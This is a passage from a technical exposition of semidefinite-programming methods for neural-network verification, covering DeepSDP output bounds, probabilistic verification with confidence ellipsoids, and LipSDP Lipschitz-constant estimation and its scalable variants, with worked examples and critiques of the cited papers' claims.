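DeepSDP applies the S-procedure to a whole network. The constraints on the neurons are already quadratic, but the input set and the safety requirement must also be written as quadratic constraints before a solver can add them all together. For the input set, Fazlyab and colleagues use a family of symmetric matrices $P$, each satisfying $s^\top P s \ge 0$ for every $x$ in the set, where $s = (x, 1)$.

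### Input sets

A box $l \le x \le u$ gives one inequality per coordinate, $(x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i) \ge 0$. Adding these with weights $2\gamma_i \ge 0$, and writing $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of the $\gamma_i$, produces

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} -2\Gamma & \Gamma(l + u) \\ (l+u)^\top \Gamma & -2\, l^\top \Gamma u \end{bmatrix}.$$

The description is exact, because a point outside the box violates the inequality of at least one coordinate.

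The solver chooses the weights, which affect how tight the bound is. On the square $-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$, each weighted sum $\gamma_1(1 - x_1^2) + \gamma_2(1 - x_2^2) \ge 0$ with positive weights describes an ellipse through the four corners. Suppose we want to bound $3x_1 + x_2$, whose maximum on the square is 4. Equal weights give a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, on which $3x_1 + x_2$ reaches $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. Weights in the ratio 3 to 1 give the ellipse $3x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 4$, which touches the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$ at the corner $(1,1)$, so the bound is exact. The best weights generally depend on the direction being bounded, so DeepSDP leaves $P$ unknown and optimises it together with the multipliers of the neurons. This is possible because $P$ is linear in the weights.

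For a polytope $Hx \le h$ with $m$ inequalities, the slacks $h_i - H_i x$ are all nonnegative, and so are the products of any two of them. A symmetric matrix $\Gamma$ of nonnegative weights, with zeros on its diagonal, combines these products into the inequality $(Hx - h)^\top \Gamma (Hx - h) \ge 0$, which corresponds to

$$P = G^\top \Gamma G, \qquad G = \begin{bmatrix} H & -h \end{bmatrix}.$$

Products of slacks are positive both where all slacks are positive and where all are negative, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. For example, the quadrant $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \ge 0$ has the single product $x_1 x_2 \ge 0$, which also holds in the opposite quadrant. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore call the description exact provided that no point strictly violates every inequality. A bounded, nonempty polytope always meets this condition. If some point did strictly violate every inequality, every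 slack would increase along the line from that point to a point in the polytope. Because slacks are affine, they would keep increasing past the second point, so the polytope would contain a ray and be unbounded.

A box is also a polytope, with $2n$ faces in $n$ dimensions and hence $2n^2 - n$ products, but the $n$ products of opposite faces already describe it. Fazlyab and colleagues found that adding the others did not tighten their bounds. That cannot be true of every problem. On the unit square, the products of opposite faces prove only that $x_1x_2 \ge -\tfrac18$, through

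$$x_1x_2 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac12 x_1(1 - x_1) + \tfrac12 x_2(1-x_2) + \tfrac12\left(x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12\right)^2 ,$$

whereas the correct bound, $x_1x_2 \ge 0$, is itself one of the omitted products. An exact description of the input set thus doesn't guarantee an exact bound.

An ellipsoid $\|Ax + b\| \le 1$ needs one weight $\mu \ge 0$. Writing $\mu\,(1 - \|Ax + b\|^2) \ge 0$ as a quadratic form in $(x, 1)$ gives its matrix $P$.

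A zonotope is the image of a unit cube under an affine map, $x = x_c + A\lambda$ with every $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and colleagues do not write its matrices $P$ explicitly. Let $L$ be the matrix that maps $(\lambda, 1)$ to $(x, 1)$. They accept any $P$ for which some nonnegative diagonal $\Gamma$ satisfies

$$L^\top P L \succeq \begin{bmatrix} -2\Gamma & \Gamma \mathbf 1 \\ \mathbf 1^\top \Gamma & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

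The right-hand side is the box matrix for $\lambda$, so its quadratic form is nonnegative on the cube, and therefore so is the left-hand side's. Treating $\lambda$ as the network's input avoids the extra matrix inequality. The first layer's weights become $W^1 A$, its biases become $W^1 x_c + b^1$, and the input set is a box. The resulting bound is at least as tight, because substituting $x = x_c + A\lambda$ turns any proof in terms of $x$ into one in terms of $\lambda$.

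### Safety requirements

With $y = f(x)$, Fazlyab and colleagues write a safety requirement as

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top S \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \le 0,$$

where $S$ is a symmetric matrix. The half-space $c^\top y \le d$ corresponds to the matrix $S$ with quadratic form $2(c^\top y - d)$. Its last diagonal entry is $-2d$, the vector $c$ fills the positions that pair $y$ with the constant 1, and all other entries are zero. A safe polytope has one such matrix for each face, and each face gets its own test with its own multipliers. The requirement may also involve the input $x$, which is useful in feedback loops, where the next state depends on both the current state and the network's command.

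A classifier with ten classes needs nine tests per image, one for each wrong class. In their tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues suggest replacing these with a single test that checks whether the scores stay inside an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is centred at the scores of the unperturbed image and is the largest that fits in the safe polytope. Strictly, no such largest ellipsoid exists, because adding the same number to every score leaves the class unchanged, which makes the safe polytope unbounded. A largest ball does exist, and its radius is the smallest gap between the correct score and another score, divided by $\sqrt2$. The single test saves time, but it can fail for a safe network whose scores move far in a direction that does not change the class.

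### The central inequality

For a network with one hidden layer,

$$v = W^1 x + b^1, \qquad w = \varphi(v), \qquad y = W^2 w + b^2,$$

every quantity is a linear function of $z = (x, w, 1)$. The three quadratic forms can therefore all be rewritten in $z$:

$$M_{\rm in}(P) = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top P \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

$$M_{\rm mid}(Q) = \begin{bmatrix} W^1 & 0 & b^1 \\ 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} W^1 & 0 & b^1 \\ 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

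$$M_{\rm out}(S) = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & W^2 & b^2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top S \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & W^2 & b^2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $Q$ ranges over the matrices of valid quadratic constraints on the activation functions. DeepSDP looks for a $P$ and a $Q$ with

$$M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) + M_{\rm out}(S) \preceq 0 .$$

If it finds them, the network is safe. To prove this, take any $x$ in the input set, run the network on it, and form $z$ from the resulting post-activations. Then $z^\top M_{\rm in}(P)\, z \ge 0$ because $x$ is in the input set, and $z^\top M_{\rm mid}(Q)\, z \ge 0$ because $w = \varphi(v)$. The three terms add up to at most zero, so $z^\top M_{\rm out}(S)\, z \le 0$, which is the safety requirement.

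Further layers change only the matrices around $P$, $Q$ and $S$. With two hidden layers, $z = (x, w^1, w^2, 1)$ and

$$\begin{bmatrix} v^1 \\ v^2 \\ w^1 \\ w^2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W^1 & 0 & 0 & b^1 \\ 0 & W^2 & 0 & b^2 \\ 0 & I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ w^1 \\ w^2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix replaces the one in $M_{\rm mid}$, and the same proof still works. A single $Q$ now covers all the neurons, so it can include multipliers that couple neurons in different layers. The tutorial instead gives each layer its own matrix $Q^k$ and adds the resulting terms. That version rules out coupling across layers but lets each layer use a different activation function.

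Without such coupling, no term multiplies neurons from non-adjacent layers, so for a half-space requirement on a deep network, most blocks of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses this pattern of zeros to replace the large matrix inequality with several smaller ones. It proves that the new program, Chordal-DeepSDP, has a solution exactly when DeepSDP does, so the decomposition adds no conservatism.

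Without $M_{\rm in}$, the result applies to all inputs instead of only those in a chosen set. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the whole network then satisfies a quadratic constraint, as a single neuron does.

### Bounds, polytopes and ellipsoids

So far $d$ has been fixed, and the program only tests whether it can certify $c^\top y \le d$. But $d$ appears linearly in a single entry of $S$, so the program can instead treat it as a variable and minimise it. This gives the smallest upper bound on $c^\top f(x)$ that these constraints can prove. Solving one such program for each of several directions $c$, chosen in advance, gives a polytope that encloses the output set. *Reach-SDP* (2020), which extends the method to feedback loops, also fixes the facet directions in advance and optimises only the offsets.

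The alternative is to look for the smallest ellipsoid $\|Cy + g\| \le 1$ that contains the outputs, with $C \succ 0$. Its volume is proportional to $1/\det C$, so the objective is to minimise $-\log\det C$, which is convex. The constraint is more awkward, because the matrix $S$ for this ellipsoid contains $C^2$ and the inequality is no longer linear in the unknowns. Since $y$ is linear in $z$, one can write $Cy + g = F^\top z$, where the entries of $F$ are affine in $C$ and $g$. Let $e$ be the vector that picks out the constant 1 from $z$. Then $M_{\rm out} = FF^\top - ee^\top$, and the Schur complement turns the central inequality into

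$$\begin{bmatrix} M_{\rm in}(P) + M_{\rm mid}(Q) - ee^\top & F \\ F^\top & -I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

which is linear in $P$, $Q$, $C$ and $g$. The matrix has only one extra row per output. Here the solver also chooses the orientation of the enclosure, so a single program suffices.

### The absolute-value network

The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$ on $[-1,1]$ is small enough to solve by hand. Its post-activations satisfy $w_1(w_1 - x) = 0$ and $w_2(w_2 + x) = 0$. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the input constraint and $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ the multipliers of these two equations. The other ReLU constraints turn out to be unnecessary for the upper bound. With $z = (x, w_1, w_2, 1)$, the inequality for $f(x) \le d$ is

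$$\begin{bmatrix} -2\gamma & \lambda_1 & -\lambda_2 & 0 \\ \lambda_1 & -2\lambda_1 & 0 & 1 \\ -\lambda_2 & 0 & -2\lambda_2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 2\gamma - 2d \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

By symmetry we can take $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = \lambda$. For fixed $x$, the largest value of the quadratic form over $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$(\lambda - 2\gamma)\, x^2 + 2\gamma - 2d + \frac1\lambda .$$

This is at most zero for every $x$ if $\gamma \ge \lambda/2$ and $2d \ge 2\gamma + 1/\lambda$. The best bound for a given $\lambda$ is therefore $d = \tfrac12(\lambda + 1/\lambda)$. It is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and $d = 1$, while interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2.

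These multipliers correspond to a short proof. Expanding two squares and using the ReLU equations gives

$$0 \le (1 + x - 2w_1)^2 = (1+x)^2 - 4w_1, \qquad 0 \le (1 - x - 2w_2)^2 = (1-x)^2 - 4w_2 .$$

Adding them yields $w_1 + w_2 \le \tfrac12(1 + x^2) \le 1$. In the form the solver works with,

$$2(1 - w_1 - w_2) = (1 - x^2) - 2w_1(w_1 - x) - 2w_2(w_2 + x) + \tfrac12(1 + x - 2w_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - x - 2w_2)^2 .$$

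The coefficient of $1 - x^2$ is $2\gamma = 1$, the coefficients of the ReLU equations are $-2\lambda = -2$, and the two squares are the remainder from the matrix inequality. Since $-w_1(w_1 - x) \ge 0$ is the sector inequality, the proof would also work for any other activation function in the sector $[0,1]$.

For the lower bound, the solver minimises $d$ subject to $-f(x) \le d$. Setting the multipliers on $w_1 \ge 0$ and $w_2 \ge 0$ to 1 and all others to 0 gives $d = 0$. The certified range is therefore $[0,1]$, which is the true range.

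Now let the network also output $x$, as $w_1 - w_2$. The output set is the V-shaped curve of points $(x, |x|)$, which is not convex. Its convex hull is a triangle of area 1. DeepSDP finds this triangle if the analyst supplies its three face directions, because two of the faces amount to $w_1 \ge 0$ and $w_2 \ge 0$ and the third is the bound just proved. If the faces can only be horizontal or vertical, the best enclosure is a rectangle of area 2. Any ellipse that contains the curve has an area of at least $4\pi/(3\sqrt3) \approx 2.42$. The shape of the enclosure can therefore add more area than the relaxation of the neurons.

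### Enclosures of larger networks

Fazlyab and colleagues tested the polytope version on ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs, and one to four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and took the inputs from a square with centre $(1,1)$ and half-width $0.1$. They first bounded the pre-activations using interval propagation. The largest network has 400 neurons, so its matrix inequality has 403 rows.

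They plotted each polytope against the output set, which they found by searching the input square exhaustively, and against the polytope from the earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. DeepSDP gave the tighter polytope, and its advantage was clearest in the deeper networks. The plots come without areas or distances, so readers can use them to rank the two methods but not to estimate how conservative they are. Part of the gap between each polytope and the output set is unavoidable, since even a perfect solver could do no better than a polytope around the convex hull of the outputs. They also plotted results for single-layer networks with up to 1,000 hidden neurons, for which they left out the coupling constraints.

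### Changing the activation constraints

The central inequality accepts any valid $Q$, so a better description of the activation function tightens the bound without changing anything else. For an undecided ReLU neuron, the polytope construction provides one. On an interval from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the graph lies in a triangle with the faces

$$w \ge 0, \qquad w \ge v, \qquad w \le U, \qquad U = \frac{u(v - l)}{u - l} .$$

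In the tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues describe the neuron by the products of these faces taken in pairs, one of which is always zero:

$$w(w - v) = 0, \qquad w(U - w) \ge 0, \qquad (w - v)(U - w) \ge 0 .$$

They recommend this description because it needs fewer constraints than the usual one, which combines the ReLU conditions with the interval. It is also tighter. In the previous section's example on $[-1, 3]$, the usual constraints proved only $w - \tfrac34 v \le \tfrac78$. The products of faces prove the correct bound of $\tfrac34$, which is the same as $w \le U$ with $U = \tfrac34(v+1)$:

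$$\tfrac34 (U - w) = (U - w)^2 + \tfrac14\, w(U - w) + \tfrac34\, (w - v)(U - w) \ge 0 .$$

Quadratic constraints cannot describe the graph of $\tanh$ exactly, so Khalife and colleagues search for good approximate ones by computer. They sample points on and off the graph, then fit a quadratic function that is positive at the points on the graph and negative at the others. A fit to finitely many points doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds on the rest of the curve, so they check each candidate with a sum-of-squares certificate, a version of the S-procedure whose multipliers are polynomials. For this check they replace $\tanh$ with polynomials plus a proven error margin. The final list for the interval $[-20, 20]$ has eight fitted constraints and $1 - w^2 \ge 0$.

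They then computed output intervals for random $\tanh$ networks with 10 to 40 inputs, two to six hidden layers and 16 to 64 neurons per layer, averaging over 100 networks for each of 27 architectures. Using only the sector $[0,1]$ and $1 - w^2 \ge 0$ in the same program made the intervals between 38.7% and 94.8% wider. Most of the width that this simpler program adds therefore comes from its description of $\tanh$, not from the S-procedure. The intervals from $\alpha$-CROWN were 7.9% narrower on average for networks with 16 neurons per layer, but with 64 they were wider for every depth and input dimension, by up to 26.6%. Their constraints need nine multipliers per neuron instead of the two that the simple constraints use, and for the largest architecture this raised the average time from 17.6 seconds to 378.

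For ReLU networks, Khalife and colleagues also apply the program to the hidden layers. They enclose each layer's post-activations in a polytope and use linear programs to bound the next layer's pre-activations over it. The face directions include the coordinate axes, and can include combinations such as $w_i + w_j$ or the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most. This polytope keeps some of the dependence between neurons that a box discards, but each face requires solving a semidefinite program. They therefore suggest that a branch-and-bound search run this step only once, on the full input set, because the bounds remain valid for every subset.

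### Random inputs

A sensor error with a normal distribution has no upper limit, so no bounded input set covers every case. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, ask instead for a lower bound on the probability that the output is safe. Let the random input $\xi$ have $n$ entries, mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They look for an ellipsoid

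$$(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu) \le r$$

that contains $\xi$ with probability at least $p$, called a confidence ellipsoid. If the network maps the whole ellipsoid into the safe set, then the output is safe whenever $\xi$ lies in the ellipsoid, and so with probability at least $p$. The random problem thus becomes an ordinary one with an ellipsoidal input set, and DeepSDP applies unchanged.

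The right $r$ depends on what is known about the distribution. For a normal distribution, it is the $p$-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives $r = n/(1-p)$. For two inputs and $p = 0.95$, $r$ is 5.99 in the normal case and 40 with Chebyshev's inequality, so the Chebyshev ellipsoid is about 2.6 times as wide.

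Suppose the $|x|$ network has a standard normal input and that outputs up to 2 are safe. The earlier proof, with $\lambda = 1/\sqrt r$, shows that $f(x) \le \sqrt r$ whenever $x^2 \le r$, so the largest $r$ we can use is 4. This certifies that the output is safe with probability at least 0.954, which is the true probability. If we knew only the input's mean and variance, we could certify 0.75.

Using a confidence ellipsoid generally makes the certified probability lower than the true one. A single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with the same input and the same limit is safe with probability 0.977, because large negative inputs are also safe. The ellipsoid excludes those inputs, so the certificate again reaches only 0.954. The gap grows with the number of inputs. If a network receives 100 independent standard normal inputs and outputs the first one, its output stays below 1.64 with probability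 0.95. But the 95% confidence ellipsoid is a ball of radius 11.15, so the method cannot certify any limit below 11.15 at that level. A tighter semidefinite program would not help, because the loss comes from the ellipsoid, which is fixed before the network is analyzed.

To find the best $p$ for a given safe half-space, we treat $r$ as an unknown. In the central inequality, $r$ is multiplied by the weight of the ellipsoid constraint, but dividing the inequality by this weight makes it linear in $r$ and the rescaled multipliers. A single semidefinite program then finds the largest $r$. If the activation constraints use intervals that depend on $r$, we have to search over trial values of $r$ instead.

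Fazlyab and colleagues focus on the reverse problem of finding the smallest ellipsoid that contains the output with at least a fixed probability $p$. They solved it with the Schur complement form for random ReLU networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and two outputs. The input was normal with mean $(1,1)$ and variances 1 and 2. They plotted the 95% output ellipsoids with 10,000 sampled outputs. Such an ellipsoid usually contains more than 95% of the outputs, because it must contain the image of the entire input ellipsoid and can also contain outputs from inputs outside that ellipsoid.

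One proposal for deeper networks is to pass an ellipsoid from layer to layer. This keeps each semidefinite program small, but it requires that no layer be wider than the one before and that the weight matrices have full rank. Otherwise the ellipsoid becomes flat in some direction and its covariance matrix has no inverse. The stacked inequality for all layers avoids these restrictions.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also assumes normally distributed inputs, but instead of a single ellipsoid it uses many regions of the input space, each with outputs that are all safe or all unsafe. A regression tree guides the search for these regions. If they do not overlap, the total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe regions is an upper bound.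 Unlike an ellipsoid centred at the mean, these regions can follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

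## Lipschitz bounds from incremental constraints

DeepSDP encloses the outputs for one chosen input set. A Lipschitz bound compares any two inputs instead. It is a number $L$ with

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where both norms are Euclidean. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. If a controller has $L = 3$ and a sensor error moves its input by at most $0.1$, its command moves by at most $0.3$, whatever the input was.

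Suppose a classifier scores the correct class for an input at least $m$ higher than every other class. The gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the change in the whole score vector. If the score vector has Lipschitz bound $L$, no perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt2 L)$ can change the predicted class, so halving $L$ doubles the certified radius.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. The source of the difficulty is visible in an earlier example, where the Lipschitz constant of $|a_1^\top x| + \dots + |a_n^\top x|$ is the greatest length of a signed sum $\pm a_1 \pm \dots \pm a_n$. That function is convex, and *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds the exact problem intractable, in the sense of parameterized complexity, even for the simplest input-convex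 networks without biases. The exact methods listed in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), such as mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, take exponential time in the worst case.

If the activation functions have slopes in $[0,1]$, no layer stretches a difference by more than the norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, so the product of these norms is a simple upper bound on $L$. For the $|x|$ network, both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$ and the product is 2, twice the true constant. The product covers the worst case, in which the first layer's largest output change points in the direction the second layer stretches most. Here the first weight matrix sends every input change along $(1,-1)$, while the second responds most strongly to $(1,1)$.

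### The LipSDP inequality

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps track of these directions. Run a network with one hidden layer on two inputs and subtract. The biases cancel, which leaves $\Delta v = W^1 \Delta x$ and $\Delta y = W^2 \Delta w$. With slopes in $[0,1]$, each neuron satisfies the incremental constraint $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$. The S-procedure then looks for multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

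$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 - \sum_i 2\lambda_i\, \Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$. If it finds them, $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz bound. With $\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_i$, the condition is the LMI

$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & -(W^1)^\top \Lambda \\ -\Lambda W^1 & 2\Lambda - (W^2)^\top W^2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

and the solver minimises $\rho$. A second hidden layer adds a row and a column of blocks:

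$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & -(W^1)^\top \Lambda_1 & 0 \\ -\Lambda_1 W^1 & 2\Lambda_1 & -(W^2)^\top \Lambda_2 \\ 0 & -\Lambda_2 W^2 & 2\Lambda_2 - (W^3)^\top W^3 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The original theorem also allowed multipliers that couple neurons, but these are invalid here. Later versions of the theorem, such as the one in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), require the multiplier matrix to be diagonal.

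For the $|x|$ network, let $d$ be the change in the input and $a$ and $b$ the changes in the two post-activations. The pre-activations change by $d$ and $-d$, so the constraints are $a(d-a) \ge 0$ and $b(-d-b) \ge 0$. The identity

$$d^2 - (a+b)^2 = (d - a + b)^2 + 2a(d-a) + 2b(-d-b)$$

has a nonnegative right-hand side, hence $|a + b| \le |d|$ and $L = 1$. Both multipliers equal 1, and the square is what remains in the LMI.

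### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues named two diagonal versions. LipSDP-Neuron gives every neuron its own multiplier. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but can be much looser. Take two neurons that do not interact, with

$$W^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each path from input to output amplifies by a factor of at most 10, but the product of the weight norms is 100. LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 10, with multipliers 100 and 1 for the two neurons. LipSDP-Layer must use the same multiplier for both neurons, so its bound is looser, at 50.5.

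The first timings came from a 9-core machine with 16 GB of memory:

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 20 s | 3.4 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100, split | 708 s | 216 s |

For the last row, Fazlyab and colleagues cut the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. This let them handle 50,000 neurons, but it lost the information about directions at every cut. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) points out that cutting by layers doesn't help when a network's layers are wide.

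On classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than the two earlier methods in the comparison. Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that the true constants were very close to a "naive lower bound", the norm of the product $W^{\ell+1}\cdots W^1$. That is not a lower bound for every network. Consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x .$$

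The network's Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. The identity function also has slopes in $[0,1]$, so no proof that uses only slope constraints can give a bound below this product. A LipSDP bound near the product is therefore nearly the best that such constraints allow, but it may still be far from the network's actual Lipschitz constant.

LipSDP gives a Lipschitz bound of 2 for this network. The LMI contains no biases, so a global LipSDP bound must hold for every choice of them. With both biases set to 1, the same weights give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which has slope 2 between $-1$ and 1, so the bound cannot be smaller than 2.

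LipSDP's bound can be loose even when the biases do not matter. The sum of three absolute values in the plane has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2, but LipSDP proves a bound of $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.12$, the same value that DeepSDP's relaxation allowed on the unit ball. The complete set of incremental constraints can close such gaps, but only for very small networks.

LipSDP is still used for controllers. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses it to bound the Lipschitz constant of a heating and cooling policy. The paper then estimates the building's Lipschitz constant from the largest ratios of output change to input change in recorded data. This estimate can be lower than the true constant, so only the bound on the policy is proven.

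### Going through the network layer by layer

Like DeepSDP's, the LipSDP matrix inequality has blocks of zeros. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses them to split the inequality into smaller ones without loosening the bound, which helps most in deep networks. The paper also introduces a sparsity parameter that tightens the estimates, but any tightening that came from coupling neurons would depend on the invalid constraint.

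*ECLipsE* (2024) goes further and never solves a joint problem. Divide the LMI by $\rho$, absorb the factor into the multipliers, and eliminate one block at a time with the Schur complement. Starting from $M_0 = I$, this gives

$$M_i = 2\Lambda_i - \Lambda_i W^i M_{i-1}^{-1} (W^i)^\top \Lambda_i ,$$

and if every $M_i$ is positive definite, the bound is

$$L^2 = \lambda_{\max}\!\left( W^{\ell+1} M_\ell^{-1} (W^{\ell+1})^\top \right).$$

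The elimination is exact, but the bound is looser because the algorithm chooses each $\Lambda_i$ without accounting for layers beyond the next one. At step $i$ it solves a small SDP for the largest $c$ with $M_i \succeq c\,(W^{i+1})^\top W^{i+1}$, so the total time grows linearly with depth.

A faster version avoids solving an SDP by setting $\Lambda_i = I/s_i$, where $s_i$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W^i M_{i-1}^{-1}(W^i)^\top$. Then $M_i \succeq I/s_i$, so $s_{i+1} \le \|W^{i+1}\|^2 s_i$, and the final bound is at most the product of the norms.

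Xu and Sivaranjani call this closed formula optimal among choices with one multiplier per layer, but the $|x|$ network is a counterexample. With a common multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the bound is $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The formula sets $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and gives $\sqrt2$, whereas solving the small SDP moves $\lambda$ towards 1 and the bound towards the true value. The formula gives a looser bound here because it does not use the next weight matrix.

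### First-order methods and convolutions

Another way to save memory is to keep the whole LMI but avoid interior-point solvers. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its smallest eigenvalue is nonnegative, so one can use gradients to minimise $\rho$ plus a penalty for a negative eigenvalue. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes EP-LipSDP, an eigenvalue reformulation of LipSDP with the same optimal bound. Its optimal solutions convert directly into LipSDP solutions.

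The equality holds at the optimum, and a first-order method may stop short of it. If the smallest eigenvalue is then $-e$, what remains proved is

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \rho\|\Delta x\|^2 + e\Big(\|\Delta x\|^2 + \sum_i \|\Delta w^i\|^2\Big).$$

This still yields a Lipschitz bound, because products of norms bound each $\|\Delta w^i\|$. These products can be very large in a deep network, so even a tiny $e$ may make the Lipschitz bound too loose to be useful.

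A convolution can be written as an ordinary weight matrix, but a single 3-by-3 filter, which has nine weights, becomes a matrix with 784 rows and columns on a 28-by-28 image (if padding preserves the image size). *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) instead treats a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the image, and the layers as successive time steps. This method is called GLipSDP.

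For MaxMin networks, the constraint that Pauli and colleagues use in computation has no products of $\Delta v$ with $\Delta w$, so the LMI is block-diagonal. It can be split, without changing the optimum, into the conditions $(W^1)^\top T_1 W^1 \preceq \rho I$, $(W^2)^\top T_2 W^2 \preceq T_1$, and so on, where $T_i$ is the multiplier matrix of layer $i$.

### How the methods compare

Xu and Sivaranjani ran 13 algorithms on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, allowing ten minutes each. LipSDP-Neuron, GLipSDP and their own most accurate method gave the tightest bounds. LipSDP's running time rose steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani call this growth exponential, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that LipSDP has a polynomial-time guarantee. The running times of GLipSDP and the methods with small SDPs grew about linearly.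 LipDiff, an eigenvalue method, gave the loosest bounds, perhaps for the reason given earlier.

They then tested networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons and ELU activations, allowing an hour per run. Unsplit LipSDP no longer finished, and GLipSDP failed beyond 60 neurons per layer. LipSDP-Neuron, applied to ten-layer pieces of the network on three processor cores, gave bounds about as tight as those from ECLipsE on one core. The closed formulas took negligible time and still gave tighter bounds than split LipSDP-Layer.

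In one 40-layer case, their most accurate method gave a bound more than $10^7$ times smaller than the one from split LipSDP-Neuron. The smaller bound holds only on a ball of radius 1, whereas the larger holds everywhere, so the two are not directly comparable. The results for these networks are also valid only if the code does not use the incorrect ELU slope formula printed in the paper.

### Small input sets

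A global Lipschitz constant must bound the slope over the whole input space, including regions far from the inputs of interest. For example, $f(x) = \max(0, |x| - \tfrac12)$ is zero on $[-0.4, 0.4]$, so it meets a safety requirement that the output be at most $0.1$ on that interval. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1, however, and combining this with $f(0) = 0$ gives only $f(x) \le 0.4$, which is too weak to prove the requirement.

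A local Lipschitz bound requires the inequality only for pairs of inputs in a given set. In the LMI, each neuron's slope interval $[0,1]$ shrinks to the slopes that can occur on that set, and Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower intervals never worsen the bound. In this example, their method for finding the intervals shows that the last neuron is inactive on the set. Its pre-activation is $-0.5$ at the centre and has Lipschitz constant 1, so it stays at or below $-0.1$. The local constant is therefore zero. Interval propagation would only have placed that pre-activation below $0.3$, which doesn't establish whether the neuron is inactive.

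In deep networks the difference can be very large. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons, whose product of norms is $3.07 \times 10^{10}$. The norm of the gradient at the centre of their input ball was $0.0015$, and no valid bound on any ball around that point can be smaller. As they reduced the radius from 5 to $1/3125$, their bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached this limit. The bound from the most accurate version of their method dropped sharply at radius $1/25$.

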